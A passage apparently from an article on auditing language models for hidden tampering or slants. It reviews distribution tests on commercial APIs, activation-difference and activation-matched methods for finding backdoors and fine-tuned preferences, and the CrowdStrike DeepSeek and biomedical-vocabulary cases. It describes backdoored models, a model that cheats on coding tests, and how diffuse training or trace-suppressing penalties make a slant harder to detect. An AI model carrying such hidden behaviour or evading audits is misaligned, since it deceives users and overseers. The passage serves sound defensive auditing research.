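All three methods flagged possible discrepancies when their inventors tried them on commercial services. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models produced different distributions from those of Meta's published weights. Chauvin and colleagues identified 37 suspected changes by tracking probabilities on 189 services for more than four months. They found 8 suspected changes among 53 services in 23 days using tied inputs.

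One of those 8 has a public explanation. Together AI's changelog records that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about the 37 earlier changes. Two didn't reply. Two said they couldn't share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

A test that detects changes in a model can be set off by new hardware, or by changes the provider makes to save money, fix a fault or improve safety. If one change in 1,000 were covert tampering, only 0.1% of alarms would be due to tampering, even with a detector that never missed a change and never raised an alarm without one. Judges of single outputs face the same base-rate problem.

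No adjustment to these tests would solve this, because they measure the size of the difference between two distributions but not its direction. A shift towards A and an equal shift towards B give the same distance. A sufficiently sensitive test would also be set off by variation between runs alone.

Comparing a service's outputs with its earlier ones misses any slant already present when the auditor took the first samples, just as comparing two checkpoints with the same slant would.

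A cheap test for any change is still a sensible first step. Chauvin and colleagues propose using theirs to decide when to begin a fuller investigation. For a slant, that investigation would mean asking the model thousands of questions about particular principals.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the model's files can compare its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, with those of another model. This avoids sampling noise, but the auditor has to work out what a difference means.

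Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens of each text. They interpreted this difference by translating it into the words it most resembles, and by adding an amplified copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. With the amplified difference added, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about a method for baking cakes.

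To measure how informative this was, the researchers gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. With the results and five questions to each model, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases and most of the specific details in 30%. Without the results, even with 50 questions to each model, the figures were 39% and 1%. The researchers told GPT-5 that each model had been fine-tuned, so these figures don't measure how often it would wrongly attribute a purpose to a model that hadn't been.

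Of the 33 models, the one closest to having a slant had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, through subliminal learning. GPT-5 identified the preference from the activation differences alone, whereas the judge in the Phantom Transfer audits seldom identified a preference from a model's answers. But the cat preference was strong, and the study included only one such model.

An auditor may not need the version from just before the tampering. When Minder and colleagues used the original pretrained model as the baseline instead, GPT-5 did about as well. The comparison then included all of the ordinary post-training too, but the narrow fine-tuning still stood out.

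The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model stores the one idea that all its training examples share. The trace faded when the examples had less in common, and broad training, the kind that produces a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A supplier preference introduced among millions of varied post-training examples might therefore be much harder to detect this way than the traces in these laboratory models.

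### Activation-matched reference models

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that doesn't need an earlier version of the suspect model. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks the topics by how much the activations still differ.

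The researchers tested ten prompts on each of 518 topics, along with prompts that contained the actual triggers. The trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models, by 7 to 205 standard deviations on the more sensitive of two measures. The method also ranked the relevant topic first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests.

It did less well on political censorship in two Chinese models. This censorship is closer to a slant because it covers a broad subject. Sensitive topics stood out by about 5 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 but by less than 1 in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant topic reached the top ten. The researchers add that their comparison can't establish whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

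The method finds triggers by comparing the suspect model with a copy that imitates its ordinary behaviour, so it cannot detect a diffuse slant in ordinary answers. If the ordinary prompts include requests to choose a supplier, the copy will learn to favour A too, and the difference between the models will disappear. The researchers say that a behaviour with no narrow activation condition is out of scope.

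### Does a weaker slant leave a weaker trace?

Neither study varied the amplitude of a slant, so there is no direct evidence of how well these tests find small ones. A rough calculation suggests that small slants could be much harder to find. Models work with the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for an even choice. Raising the probability of A from 50% to 99% increases this value by 4.6, while raising it to 52% increases it by 0.08, about 57 times less. If the trace shrank in proportion, a topic that stood out by 10 standard deviations under the 99% preference would stand out by less than 0.2 under the 52% preference.

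The experiments suggest that the relationship is less regular than that. A trace of the Harry Potter backdoor appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when related topics already stood out but the backdoor still misfired on many inputs. In later versions, the researchers added a training penalty for differing from a clean model. In one of these, the backdoor activated on 43% of the inputs that should have set it off, and Harry Potter still ranked 9th of the 518 topics. In another, it activated on only 13%, and the topic fell to 86th. Because the penalty acted directly on the trace, these versions don't show how visible the trace would be if the behaviour were weak for other reasons.

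Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer examples weakened both the trace and the model's learning of the false facts. But when they made the training data more varied, the trace weakened faster than the learning did in two of the three models they tested, so a weak trace is poor evidence that a slant is small.

### Two slants that appeared only in volume

Investigators have found real statistical shifts by counting results across many outputs, even though no single output revealed them. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. About 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities when the request mentioned no such subject, compared with 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

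An insecure program is about 1.4 times as likely under the second condition as under the first, so one insecure program is weak evidence of a difference. Detecting a difference of 8.2 percentage points with 80% power takes about 410 programs per condition. The effect is closer to an unreliable triggered behaviour than to a diffuse slant, because it depends on what the request mentions.

The difference doesn't show that DeepSeek planted anything. CrowdStrike suggested that the difference could be an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, much as narrow training on harmful data can have broad side effects. Mentioning an industrial system in a particular place may also change the kind of program the model writes. Because CrowdStrike tried several sensitive subjects, the largest difference it found probably overstates the typical one.

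The other case comes from scientific writing. In *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) counted words in about 15 million biomedical abstracts. For each word, they compared the share of abstracts containing it in 2024 with the share expected from earlier years. The difference is an amplitude measured against a baseline of past usage. Words such as "delves" had become far more common, and the researchers estimated from the excess that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

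This was possible because the sample was so large. In a million abstracts, the standard error for a word that appears in 1% of them is only 0.01 percentage points, so even tiny shifts can be distinguished from sampling noise. The baseline is again the weak point. Vocabulary changes with fashion and new research topics, and scientists may pick up words from machine-written text without using a model themselves. A sudden change of topic is a less likely explanation, because most of the excess words in 2024 were stylistic, whereas most of those in the pandemic years concerned the disease. But researchers can't tell from the count which abstracts a model helped to write, since people already used words like "delves" before chatbots existed.
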